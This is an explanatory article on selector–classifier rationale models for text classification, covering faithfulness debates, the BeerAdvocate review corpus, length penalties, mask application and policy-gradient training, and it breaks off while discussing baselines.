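# Selector–classifier models for text: training extractive explanations with policy gradients and continuous relaxations

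## How a selector and a classifier produce an explanation

A selector–classifier model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads a whole text and picks out a few of its words. The second, the classifier, receives only those words and predicts a label, such as the topic of a news article or the number of stars a reviewer gave. Because the prediction is based only on the picked words, the model can show them to a user as the explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design for text, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) builds on it and applies it to both film reviews and images.

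An ordinary neural classifier returns a label without a reason, which makes its decisions hard to check. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes what a person could do with the selected words. Someone disputing a decision could object that the model left out a relevant sentence, or that the selected words point to a different outcome. A developer could separate errors where the model selected the wrong passage from those where it selected the right passage but still predicted wrongly, which need different fixes. A user who does not know the right answer could use the selected words to decide how far to trust the model's answer.

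### The two networks on one beer review

Lei and colleagues illustrate the design with a beer review of about sixty words. The reviewer doubts that the beer is "true to style" but finds it delicious, then praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", mentions the finish and the limited carbonation, and ends with the aroma. The reviewer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell.

Suppose the model has to predict the rating for look. The selector reads all sixty words and gives each one a probability of selection. These probabilities yield a mask, a list with one entry per word, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "drop". Here the mask holds six ones, covering the phrase about the colour, and zeros everywhere else, so the selection rate (the share of words that the model keeps) is about a tenth. The classifier then receives the six words and predicts a rating, ideally one close to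 five stars. In symbols, if $x$ is the text and $z$ the mask, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \text{classifier}(z \odot x), \qquad z \in \{0,1\}^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $\odot$ means that each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) is multiplied by its mask entry.

The selected words are called the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this term because it suggests that the model chose the words with human-like intent, but it remains in common use.

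Each selection probability depends on the entire review. In the 2016 model, the selector consists of two recurrent networks that process the text word by word, one forwards and the other backwards, so the probability for "ruby" can reflect anything before or after it.

The training data contain reviews and ratings, but no marks showing which words the selector should pick. In joint training, the two networks learn together from the ratings alone. Lei and colleagues want a rationale to be short and coherent, and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Early in training the masks are close to random. A mask that happens to keep the colour phrase lets the classifier predict the look rating fairly well, while one that keeps "not sure" and "bound together" does not, so training shifts the selector towards masks of the first sort. The selector needs a competent classifier to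 learn which words are useful, but the classifier needs useful words to become competent, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and two ways to probe them

An explanation can look right and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may well be worse than having no account.

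People therefore cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Overlap between the selected words and the words human annotators marked measures plausibility, because annotators know what they would have relied on but cannot see what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a critic who looks hard enough can find a counterexample to almost every method.

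*ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), defines sufficiency as how well the selected words alone support the prediction, and comprehensiveness as how much the prediction suffers when those words are removed. The colour phrase may well be sufficient for a high look rating, but it need not be comprehensive, because the rest of the review still mentions a "relatively brilliant finish", from which a model could reach much the same score.

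It is easy to read too much into a sufficiency score. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that the sufficiency scores of human-marked rationales did not predict how much a classifier improved when it learned from them. The scores reflected the effect of the remaining text on the prediction.

### How this differs from attention and saliency

Some ways of highlighting words take less computation and need no second network. Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each position in the text a weight and passes on the weighted average. Colouring the words by these weights shows which positions received the most weight, but it doesn't necessarily explain the network's output.

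Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines the term. They also found that alternative weights exist but did poorly on a diagnostic test they proposed. These experiments did not settle whether attention is useful as an explanation.

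The structural objection is harder to answer. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that the network mixes information from different words before attention assigns its weights. The vector at the position of "color" may carry information from "delicious" two lines earlier. A high weight on that position therefore applies to an unknown mix of words, and highlighting the word "color" is misleading.

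Saliency methods avoid part of this difficulty because they trace influence from the output back to the input words. One method multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Another blanks out a word and measures how much the prediction changes. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recommend such methods over attention for developers who want to know which words mattered. They also note that blanking out a word produces a text unlike anything in the network's training data, so the prediction may change because the input is odd, regardless of what the missing word contributed.

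Attention and saliency scores rank the words of a text, but the network computes its prediction from all of them, including those below the cut-off. A selector–classifier model removes the unselected words before the classifier runs. The classifier also trains on the shortened texts from the start, so an input with most of its words missing resembles its training data.

### What the design guarantees and what it leaves open

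This design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words of the text. As Jain and colleagues stress, this holds however complicated the classifier is, so a builder can use a large, opaque network and still know exactly which words it received.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier receives the words' own vectors, from before any network has mixed in their context. If it received the selector's internal vectors for the six colour words, those would also carry information from the other fifty-odd words. The guarantee also doesn't cover the words' positions. Dai and Goebel replace each dropped word with a vector of zeros and add position information after the masking, so their classifier can still use the positions of the kept words in the text.

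The guarantee does not cover the selector. The selector read the whole review, and the design doesn't show why it chose these six words. It might have inferred a high rating from "delicious", then given the classifier the colour phrase because the classifier reliably predicts a high rating from such phrases. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The highlighted phrase would look sensible, but the decision would have rested on a word that isn't highlighted. In the extreme case, label encoding, the selector's choice of words signals the label regardless of what those words mean.

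Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that the two-network structure alone provides no interpretability when both networks are flexible enough. They compare the rationale to the last internal layer of an image classifier, which is also a condensed summary used to compute the final prediction. Hardly anyone offers that layer as an explanation, because the network that produced it is a black box. Because a rationale consists of readable words, it may look more like a reason than it is. In a small user study, they showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten of a model's selections, then changed one word in sentences and asked the students to match selections to the original and altered versions. The students got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing.

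Researchers still disagree about whether to call the design faithful. DeYoung and colleagues regarded models of this kind as faithful by construction and did not run their faithfulness measures on them. Dai and Goebel also equate the guarantee with faithfulness, whereas *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists the dominant selector among the design's persistent defects. Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies whether the rationale is meant to explain the behaviour of the classifier or of both networks together. The rationale is an exact account of what the classifier used, but only a hypothesis, still to be tested, about why the two networks together gave five stars. Users usually want the latter explanation.

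### Names for the two networks

The literature still has no fixed names for the two parts. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses "proposal network" and "classification network" where others use "generator" and "predictor". "Encoder" is especially confusing because it means the classifier in the original paper and the selector in the *ERASER* benchmark.

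| Work | Selector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | generator | encoder |
| DeYoung and colleagues | encoder | decoder |
| Jain and colleagues | extractor | predictor, classifier |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | selector | predictor |
| Zheng and colleagues | selector | classifier, predictor |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | rationale selector | classifier, predictor |
| Dai and Goebel | generator | predictor |

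### The BeerAdvocate corpus

The beer review comes from a collection that became widely used for testing these models. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate each beer for feel, look, smell and taste and add an overall score. Lei and colleagues report an average review length of 144.9 words. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and use them as the only training signal.

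In a small part of the corpus, each sentence is also labelled with the aspect it discusses. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowd workers to label the sentences, but the workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer. These two independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences) and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Lei and colleagues list 994 annotated reviews and test their rationales on them.

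These labels are coarse because they mark the topic of a whole sentence rather than the words that justify a rating. They therefore give a lenient measure of plausibility. A selected word counts as correct if it lies anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect, so in the example "with" and "amount" would score as well as "ruby".

The ratings are also correlated, with an average of 63.5% between pairs and 79.1% between taste and the overall score. People who enjoy a beer tend to like its colour too, so a model can predict the look rating fairly well from remarks about flavour. To weaken these correlations, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each aspect's rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste, whose correlation with the overall score was still above 50%.

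### Why gradients stop at the mask

Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how the error would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these gradients by passing derivatives backwards from the error through each operation that led to it, so each operation must have a useful derivative.

Ordinary backpropagation cannot train the selector through a mask of 0s and 1s. Suppose the selector gives "ruby" a probability of 0.70 and the model keeps every word above 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.71 leaves the mask entry at 1, so the classifier's input and error stay the same. The derivative of the error with respect to this probability is therefore zero, as it is at every other value except 0.5, where the entry jumps and no derivative exists. Setting the entry to 1 at random with probability 0.70 does not help, because the result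 is still either 0 or 1. The classifier can learn as usual from the words it receives, but the selector gets no gradient from the error.

One could instead average over all masks. The expected cost,

$$\sum_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} p(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z, x, y),$$

weights the cost of each mask, given the true label $y$, by the probability $p(z \mid x)$ that the selector assigns to it. This average changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so it has a perfectly good gradient. The trouble is the number of terms. Each word is either in or out, which makes $2^n$ masks, and for a review of 145 words that is about $4.5 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that ran the classifier on a billion masks per second would need more than $10^{27}$ years for one review. Even if the model had to keep exactly ten words, some $8 \times 10^{14}$ masks would remain. Nor does it help in general if the selector decides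 about each word independently, because the classifier judges the kept words in combination and the cost does not split into one part per word.

Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of this sum from a few sampled masks, a method called policy gradient. The main alternative, continuous relaxation, lets the mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during training, so a small change in the selector changes the classifier's input.

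## Setting the objective and applying the mask

The expected cost needs a definition of what a single mask costs. Lei and colleagues add two penalties to the prediction error:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \lVert \text{classifier}(z \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second counts the selected words. The third counts switches, the places where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ stay fixed during training, which adjusts both networks to lower the average loss over reviews and over the masks the selector samples. The penalties depend only on the mask, so they affect the selector directly and the classifier only through the words it receives.

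### What a phrase costs

For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. Their selectors for the look rating kept 13 or 14% of the words, which is about 19 words in an average review.

With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, selecting any 19 words adds 0.0057 to the penalty. If the words form one phrase in the middle of the review, there are two switches, which add 0.0012 and bring the penalty to 0.0069. If all 19 words are isolated, there are 38 switches and the penalty is 0.0285. Neural classifiers given the full text had a mean squared error of about 0.009, or a typical error of just under half a star. The penalty for one phrase is a little smaller than this mean squared error, and the penalty for isolated words is about three times as large as the error.

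The same weights determine which single words are worth adding. Extending a phrase by one word adds 0.0003 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile if the squared error falls by more than that. A new isolated word adds 0.0015. Filling a one-word gap between two phrases lowers the penalty by 0.0009 because it removes two switches. Any gap of up to three words is worth filling even if its words do nothing for the prediction, so a highlighted phrase may include words that didn't matter.

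Weights that work well for one task can be useless for another, because their effect depends on the length of the texts and the scale of the prediction error. When Lei and colleagues applied the model to finding similar questions on a technical forum, with a different prediction loss, they used values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.008 and 0.015, at least twenty times as large.

### The prediction term as a bound on the likelihood

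Squared error suits ratings. For classes such as "positive" and "negative", the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, put this on a probabilistic footing by treating the mask as a hidden variable. The model's probability for the true label is then an average over masks, and Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives

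$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log P(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the expected cross-entropy, so lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the labels. The same holds for squared error if we treat the classifier's output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the selector samples two masks equally often, and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The logarithm of the average probability is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. If the selector always chose the better mask, both sides of the bound would equal −0.11. The objective thus favours a selector that settles on a reliable mask over one that often passes on useless words. This suits explanation, because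 a user wants one rationale rather than a random choice among several.

The bound does not reward short rationales. As Bastings and colleagues note, the selector could keep the whole text, and the model would then be an ordinary classifier.

Minimising the prediction term also doesn't ensure that the selector finds all the evidence for a label. Minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the mutual information between the selected words and the label, which measures how much the words reduce uncertainty about the label. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) show that this has diminishing returns. In a comment such as "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other half hardly changes the loss and gives the selector almost no gradient. They propose maximising the length of the classifier's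 vector representation of the selected words instead, because networks respond weakly to features they have not learned. They report better rationales than with cross-entropy on four text datasets and one graph dataset. Most models still use the prediction loss, and their builders should expect the selector to find only enough evidence to predict the label.

### Controlling the length

A builder usually has a length in mind, such as a tenth of the text, but $\lambda_1$ sets the penalty per selected word, so the resulting length is known only after training. Jain and colleagues ran 20 hyperparameter searches per dataset for a model of this kind, and in many of them the selector kept either the entire document or nothing instead of the desired length. Later penalties therefore include the target length. In the table, $k$ is the number of selected words, $n$ the number of words in the text and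 $d$ the target share.

| Work | Length penalty, apart from its weight | Effect below the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | $k$ (no target) | always favours fewer words |
| Jain and colleagues | $\max(0,\ k/n - d)$ | none |
| Liu and colleagues | $\lvert k/n - d \rvert$ | favours more words, with constant force |
| Dai and Goebel | $(k - nd)^2$ | favours more words, more strongly the further off |

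Recent papers tend to penalise selecting either more or fewer tokens than the target. Liu and colleagues use the absolute distance from the target, which they take from a 2020 paper by Chang and colleagues, and call it the most widely used constraint. Dai and Goebel square the distance. Their film reviews have 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a target of 10% is 25.6 tokens. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.16 for a mask that selects 26 tokens, 19 for one that selects 30 and 595 for one that selects 50. The penalty is negligible for small deviations but soon outweighs the prediction loss as they grow. Their models for these reviews selected between 9.7% and 10.3% of tokens on average, although Dai and Goebel had to set the target for one of them to 9.5%.

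However, a two-sided penalty imposes roughly the same share of selected words on every text. If two words settle the label of a long review, the selector still has to pick two dozen more, and because of the diminishing returns described above, the prediction loss gives little guidance on which ones to choose. A one-sided penalty does not force this padding, but it does not guarantee the intended length.

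Setting a target reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Dai and Goebel's largest text model lost 0.2 percentage points when it kept about 10% of each film review. Their largest image model lost 11.7 points on a task with 20 classes when it kept about 15% of each image.

Other current work avoids a fixed penalty per selected unit in different ways. Brinner and Zarrieß penalise mainly the square of the selected share, with no target. Going from a tenth to a fifth of the text roughly quadruples their penalty, so each additional word adds more than the one before. *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026), which selects patches of images, uses a reward that peaks at a target length and counts only when the prediction succeeds. This is meant to keep the selector from being rewarded for short selections before it has learned to make useful ones. Bastings and colleagues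 adjust the penalty weights automatically during training by Lagrangian relaxation, and other designs build an exact word budget into the selector.

### The information-bottleneck prior

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive a length penalty from a principle of compression. Let $X$ be the full text, $S$ the selected text and $Y$ the label. A good selection should carry little information about the text and much about the label, so the aim is to minimise

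$$\beta\, I(X;S) - I(S;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the price of information about the text. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so the derivation replaces each with a bound.

The term $I(S;Y)$ depends on the true probability of the label given the selected text. Replacing this probability with the classifier's estimate $q$ gives a lower bound on $I(S;Y)$, because the expected log-probability of the label is never higher under $q$ than under the true distribution. Maximising this bound means minimising the usual cross-entropy.

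The term $I(X;S)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the selections made for a particular text and the selections made across all texts. The distribution across all texts is intractable. Substituting any fixed distribution, called the prior, can only increase the average divergence, which gives an upper bound. Paranjape and colleagues choose a prior that keeps each sentence with the same probability $\pi$, whatever the text. If the selector keeps sentence $j$ with probability $\theta_j$, independently of the others, the loss becomes

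$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log q(y \mid z \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \left[\theta_j \log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right].$$

One step in this derivation is weak. The full divergence contains another term, which reflects the information in the selected sentences. The paper drops this term as a constant, assuming that the selection probabilities are uncorrelated with the probability of the text. Even under that assumption, the term is constant only if the average selection rate already equals $\pi$. The remaining penalty on the mask ignores content, so it is the same for a detailed sentence as for an uninformative one. The paper acknowledges that a mask of all ones is independent of the text but passes on all of it, and keeps $\pi$ below one half to avoid this.

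With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the penalty for a sentence is 0 if its selection probability is 0.2, 1.61 if the probability is 1, and 0.22 if it is 0. A selector that ignored the text and gave every sentence a probability of 0.2 would therefore minimize the penalty. When every probability is 0 or 1, the penalty reduces to a constant plus 1.39 per selected sentence, which is a fixed penalty per selected sentence, like $\lambda_1$. This means $\pi$ acts as a target only while the selector is still uncertain.

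In 2020, Paranjape and colleagues used BERT-base, a pretrained language model from 2018, to compare this with a penalty that applies only above the target. The table gives their results on five tasks from the *ERASER* benchmark. Task scores are F1 scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Task | Target share | Share reached: threshold / prior | Task score: threshold / prior / full text |
|---|---|---|---|
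| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 83.3 / 84.7 / 89.5 |
| MultiRC (checking answers) | 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 61.7 / 62.1 / 66.8 |
| Movies (sentiment) | 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 81.8 / 84.0 / 91.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.22 | 63.7 / 65.2 / 65.6 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 44.7 / 46.3 / 52.1 |

The prior clearly controls the average length better. That alone is weak evidence of good selection, since the selector that ignores the text would also hit the target. The gains in task score, between 0.4 and 2.2 points, are better evidence, but the test may have favoured the prior. At test time every model kept the top-scoring sentences up to the target share, so on BoolQ the classifier trained with the threshold penalty went from receiving 4% of the sentences in training to 20% in the test.

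Agreement with human-marked rationales also rose, by 0.6 to 5.2 points on an overlap score. On Movies and MultiRC, however, counting the whole text as the rationale scored higher than any selector trained without human markings. Although the selectors were trained only on labels, the paper tuned its settings, including $\pi$, to maximise this agreement, using human-marked development data and, for the beer reviews, the test set itself.

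Without such markings, a builder still has to choose a target. Paranjape and colleagues tried to learn the target along with the networks. Under the threshold penalty, the target and the selection rate both rose to nearly 1, which avoids the penalty. The information-bottleneck version learned sensible values (0.45 on Movies and 0.14 on FEVER), but only after they restored the dropped term with a weight set by hand.

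### Independent and sequential selection

The selector's probability for a whole mask can take two forms. An independent selector decides about each word separately once it has read the text, while a sequential selector also takes its earlier decisions into account:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

If an independent selector gives each of the six words in "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" a probability of 0.7, it samples the complete phrase only about 12% of the time ($0.7^6$). Most of its masks are fragments, with extra switches between kept and dropped words. A sequential selector can choose the first word with probability 0.7 and then almost surely keep the rest. It can also pick just one of two equally good phrases, whereas an independent selector that gives each phrase an even chance will sometimes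 keep both and sometimes neither.

In the 2016 experiments, this flexibility made little difference. Lei and colleagues measured the share of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect. The independent selector reached 94.8% for look, 93.8% for smell and 79.3% for palate, and the sequential one reached 96.3%, 95.1% and 80.2%. Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the 2016 model and got 94.8% for look instead of the original 96.3%, so reimplementing the model can shift the figure as much as changing the selector. The sequential selector learned faster, though. The two probably perform similarly after training because a trained selector's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so choosing each word independently does no harm.

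An independent selector can sample all words at once, while a sequential one must sample them one by one. Independence also makes it possible to calculate the expected number of selected words and switches from the probabilities, without sampling. Liu and colleagues, like Dai and Goebel, sample each word independently and, where they encourage coherence, use only a switch penalty to do so.

### Applying the mask before words mix

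The mask has to act on the words' own vectors, before the network mixes in any context. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, this mixing starts in the first layer. Setting the vector at "delicious" to zero after that layer still leaves information about the word in the neighbouring vectors.

One way to apply the mask is to zero the dropped words' vectors before the classifier's first layer, so their content never enters. Another is to give the classifier the full text but block attention to the dropped positions. This block must cover every layer, since a single open layer would let the content through. Paranjape and colleagues apply the same mask in all layers and attention heads of their classifier. However, their formula multiplies the mask by sentence vectors that the selector has already computed using the surrounding sentences. Taken literally, this would pass information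 from dropped sentences to the classifier, so a reimplementation should give the classifier the original words instead.

You can test whether information about dropped words leaks to the classifier by keeping the mask fixed, turning off any randomness in the classifier, and replacing a dropped word with a different one. The prediction should not change at all.

### Zeros, mask tokens or deletion

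Multiplying word vectors by the mask is the most common method, partly because it suits gradient-based training. The classifier's input at word $t$ is $z_t$ times the word's vector, so one can compute the derivative of the error with respect to $z_t$, which continuous relaxations use. However, pretrained transformers were not trained on zero vectors in place of words. Jain and colleagues warn that this may harm training, especially if the network's lower layers are frozen to save computation.

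A mask token is a more normal placeholder for BERT, which was pretrained to predict words hidden behind such tokens. But only about 15% of the tokens were chosen for prediction in pretraining, whereas a rationale that keeps 13% of the text hides the other 87%. Gradients can still reach the selector if the input is written as $z_t x_t + (1 - z_t)\,m$, where $m$ is the mask token's vector.

The remaining option is to delete the dropped words and close up the text. Jain and colleagues train their classifier on such extracts. The input then contains only real words, and its shorter length saves computation. But the classifier never processes a deleted word, so backpropagation gives no gradient for that word's mask entry. Deletion therefore works with policy gradients, which need only the loss for each sampled mask, or with networks trained separately, as Jain and colleagues' are.

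### What positions and gaps still reveal

Replacing dropped words with zeros or mask tokens leaves every kept word in its original position, which can help the classifier. Some beer reviewers discuss appearance, smell and feel in a fixed order, so "nice" near the beginning probably describes the look and "nice" near the end something else. A user who sees only the word "nice" will not know that its position contributed to the prediction. Recurrent classifiers can also detect gaps between kept words. In the model of Bastings and colleagues, the network still takes a step at each dropped word, with a zero vector as input, so its final state can depend on how many words were dropped between the kept ones.

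Positions can carry far more information than this. A single kept word in a 145-word review can be in any of 145 positions, more than enough to encode a star rating in half-star steps. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that their design remains vulnerable to covert channels between the two networks.

Deletion removes the gaps between the selected words but keeps their order and number. A two-sided length penalty keeps that number near a target, which limits what the classifier can learn from it. Deletion can also produce phrases that the text does not contain. The beer reviewer was "not sure" that the beer was true to style but found it "delicious". If the selector kept only "not" and "delicious", the classifier would receive "not delicious".

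The way an explanation is displayed should match how the mask was applied. If the classifier received a shortened text, highlighting the selected words in the full review shows users context that the classifier never had. If the classifier received zeros or mask tokens in place of the unselected words, listing only the selected words hides positions that the classifier could use.

In tasks with a question, the question is another unmasked input. Paranjape and colleagues always pass all of it to the classifier because they regard it as essential for the answer. The rationale therefore covers only the document, and the classifier may be answering partly from the wording of the question. On BoolQ, their model scored 65.2 with a fifth of the sentences and 65.6 with all of them, but without a score for the question alone, we can't tell how much the selected sentences contributed.

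## Training the selector with policy gradients

The expected cost is a sum over $2^n$ masks, too many to compute, but a few sampled masks are enough to estimate its gradient. The estimator, known as REINFORCE, policy gradient or score-function gradient, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Here the policy is the selector's probability distribution over masks, an action is one sampled mask, and the reward is the negative of the cost.

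### The two gradients

Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of the selector and $\psi$ for those of the classifier. For one text, the expected cost is

$$J(\phi,\psi)=\sum_z p_\phi(z\mid x)\,\text{cost}_\psi(z,x,y).$$

Lei and colleagues derive both gradients from this sum. The selector's parameters affect only the probabilities, because a given mask costs the same however likely the selector was to choose it. Differentiating term by term therefore gives

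$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}=\sum_z \text{cost}_\psi(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial p_\phi(z\mid x)}{\partial \phi}.$$

This is still a sum over all masks, and its terms no longer carry the probabilities as weights, so it isn't an average that sampling could estimate. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_\phi(z\mid x)$ brings the weights back:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}=\sum_z p_\phi(z\mid x)\,\text{cost}_\psi(z,x,y)\,\frac{1}{p_\phi(z\mid x)}\frac{\partial p_\phi(z\mid x)}{\partial \phi}.$$

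Since $(\log f)'=f'/f$, the last two factors are the derivative of the mask's log-probability, and

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\text{cost}_\psi(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\phi(z\mid x)}{\partial \phi}\right].$$

One can now sample a few masks from the selector and average the bracket over them. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off.

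The classifier's gradient is simpler. Its parameters affect the cost but not the probabilities, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi}=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\frac{\partial\, \text{cost}_\psi(z,x,y)}{\partial \psi}\right].$$

This is ordinary backpropagation on sampled masks. The length and switch penalties drop out because they don't depend on the classifier.

The two networks receive very different amounts of information from a sampled mask. Backpropagation gives the classifier a separate derivative for each of its parameters. The selector gets a single number, the cost. For an independent selector, let $a_t$ be the logit of word $t$, the unbounded number that the selector converts into the probability $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-a_t})$. Then $\partial \log p/\partial a_t = z_t - p_t$, and the estimated gradient for that logit is

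$$\text{cost}\times(z_t-p_t).$$

The same cost multiplies the entry for every word. If a mask keeps "ruby", "bound" and "together" and the prediction is good, the cost doesn't show that "ruby" was responsible. That becomes clear only over many masks, because those that keep "ruby" have a lower cost on average.

An advantage of policy gradients is that the selector's loss need not be differentiable with respect to the mask. The model can therefore delete words outright, and the loss can include an exact count of switches between selected and unselected words or a measure such as the number of wrong predictions. The classifier also trains on masks of zeros and ones, the same kind it receives in use.

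### The training loop

A complete training step looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of texts with their labels.
2. Run the selector on each text to get the selection probabilities.
3. Sample one or more masks per text and record the log-probability of each mask. A sequential selector does steps 2 and 3 together, word by word.
4. Run the classifier on each masked text. Add the length and switch penalties to the prediction error, which gives one cost per mask.
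5. Average the prediction errors over the masks and backpropagate them through the classifier.
6. Subtract a baseline, such as the average cost, from each cost and treat the result as a constant. Multiply it by the mask's log-probability, average over the masks, and backpropagate through the selector.
7. Update both networks and the baseline, then return to step 1.

Step 6 treats the cost as a constant because automatic differentiation would otherwise send a second gradient into the classifier, multiplied by the log-probability of the mask. Log-probabilities are negative, so this extra gradient would train the classifier to increase its own error. Progress should be measured by the cost itself, not the product in step 6, because only the product's gradient is meaningful.

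Lei and colleagues call the result a doubly stochastic gradient because both the texts and the masks are sampled randomly. They mention variance reduction, which includes the baseline in step 6, only as a possible extension.

### How noisy the estimate is

Take a text of one word with selection probability 0.5. The cost is 0.2 if the selector keeps the word and 0.6 if it drops it. The expected cost is $0.6-0.4p$, and $p$ changes with the logit at a rate of $p(1-p)=0.25$, so the true gradient in the logit is −0.1. Training moves against the gradient and should therefore raise the logit. A single sampled mask gives one of two estimates:

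| Sampled mask | Cost | $z-p$ | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word kept | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| word dropped | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Without a baseline, the two estimates average to the true gradient, −0.1, but half the time the sign is wrong. This happens when the better mask is sampled, and the update then makes that mask less likely. Both costs are positive, so each update lowers the probability of whichever mask was sampled, and lowers it more for the worse mask. Subtracting the mean cost of 0.4 makes the better mask's cost negative, and both samples then give exactly the true gradient.

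Real texts have many words, and there the baseline helps much less. Suppose that a review has 145 words, each with selection probability 0.5, and that each one independently lowers the cost by 0.4 when kept. The numbers are unrealistically large, but they keep the true gradient for each logit at −0.1. With the mean cost as the baseline, the estimate for word $t$ is

$$-0.4\,(z_t-\tfrac12)\sum_{s}(z_s-\tfrac12) \;=\; -0.1\;-\;0.4\,(z_t-\tfrac12)\sum_{s\neq t}(z_s-\tfrac12).$$

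The second part comes from the other 144 words. It averages zero, but its variance is $0.4^2\times 0.25\times 144\times 0.25 = 1.44$, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 around −0.1. An estimate from one sampled mask has the right sign about 53% of the time, and averaging over 144 masks would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the size of the gradient. Making each word's effect smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks the gradient and the noise by the same factor.

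The baseline is still useful. If the cost in this example is zero when the selector keeps everything, the mean cost is 29, and the standard deviation without a baseline would be about 14.5.

Actual training is easier than the example for two reasons. First, usually only a few words matter. If six of the 145 affect the cost, the standard deviation for each of those six is about 0.22. (The other 139 have a true gradient of zero but receive noise of about the same size.) Second, the selector shares its parameters across all words and reviews, so some of the noise cancels within a batch. If 256 reviews all required the same change and their noise were independent, averaging over the batch would divide the standard deviation by 16. The real gain is smaller because different reviews require different changes.

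### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting a number $b$ from every cost leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all masks add up to 1:

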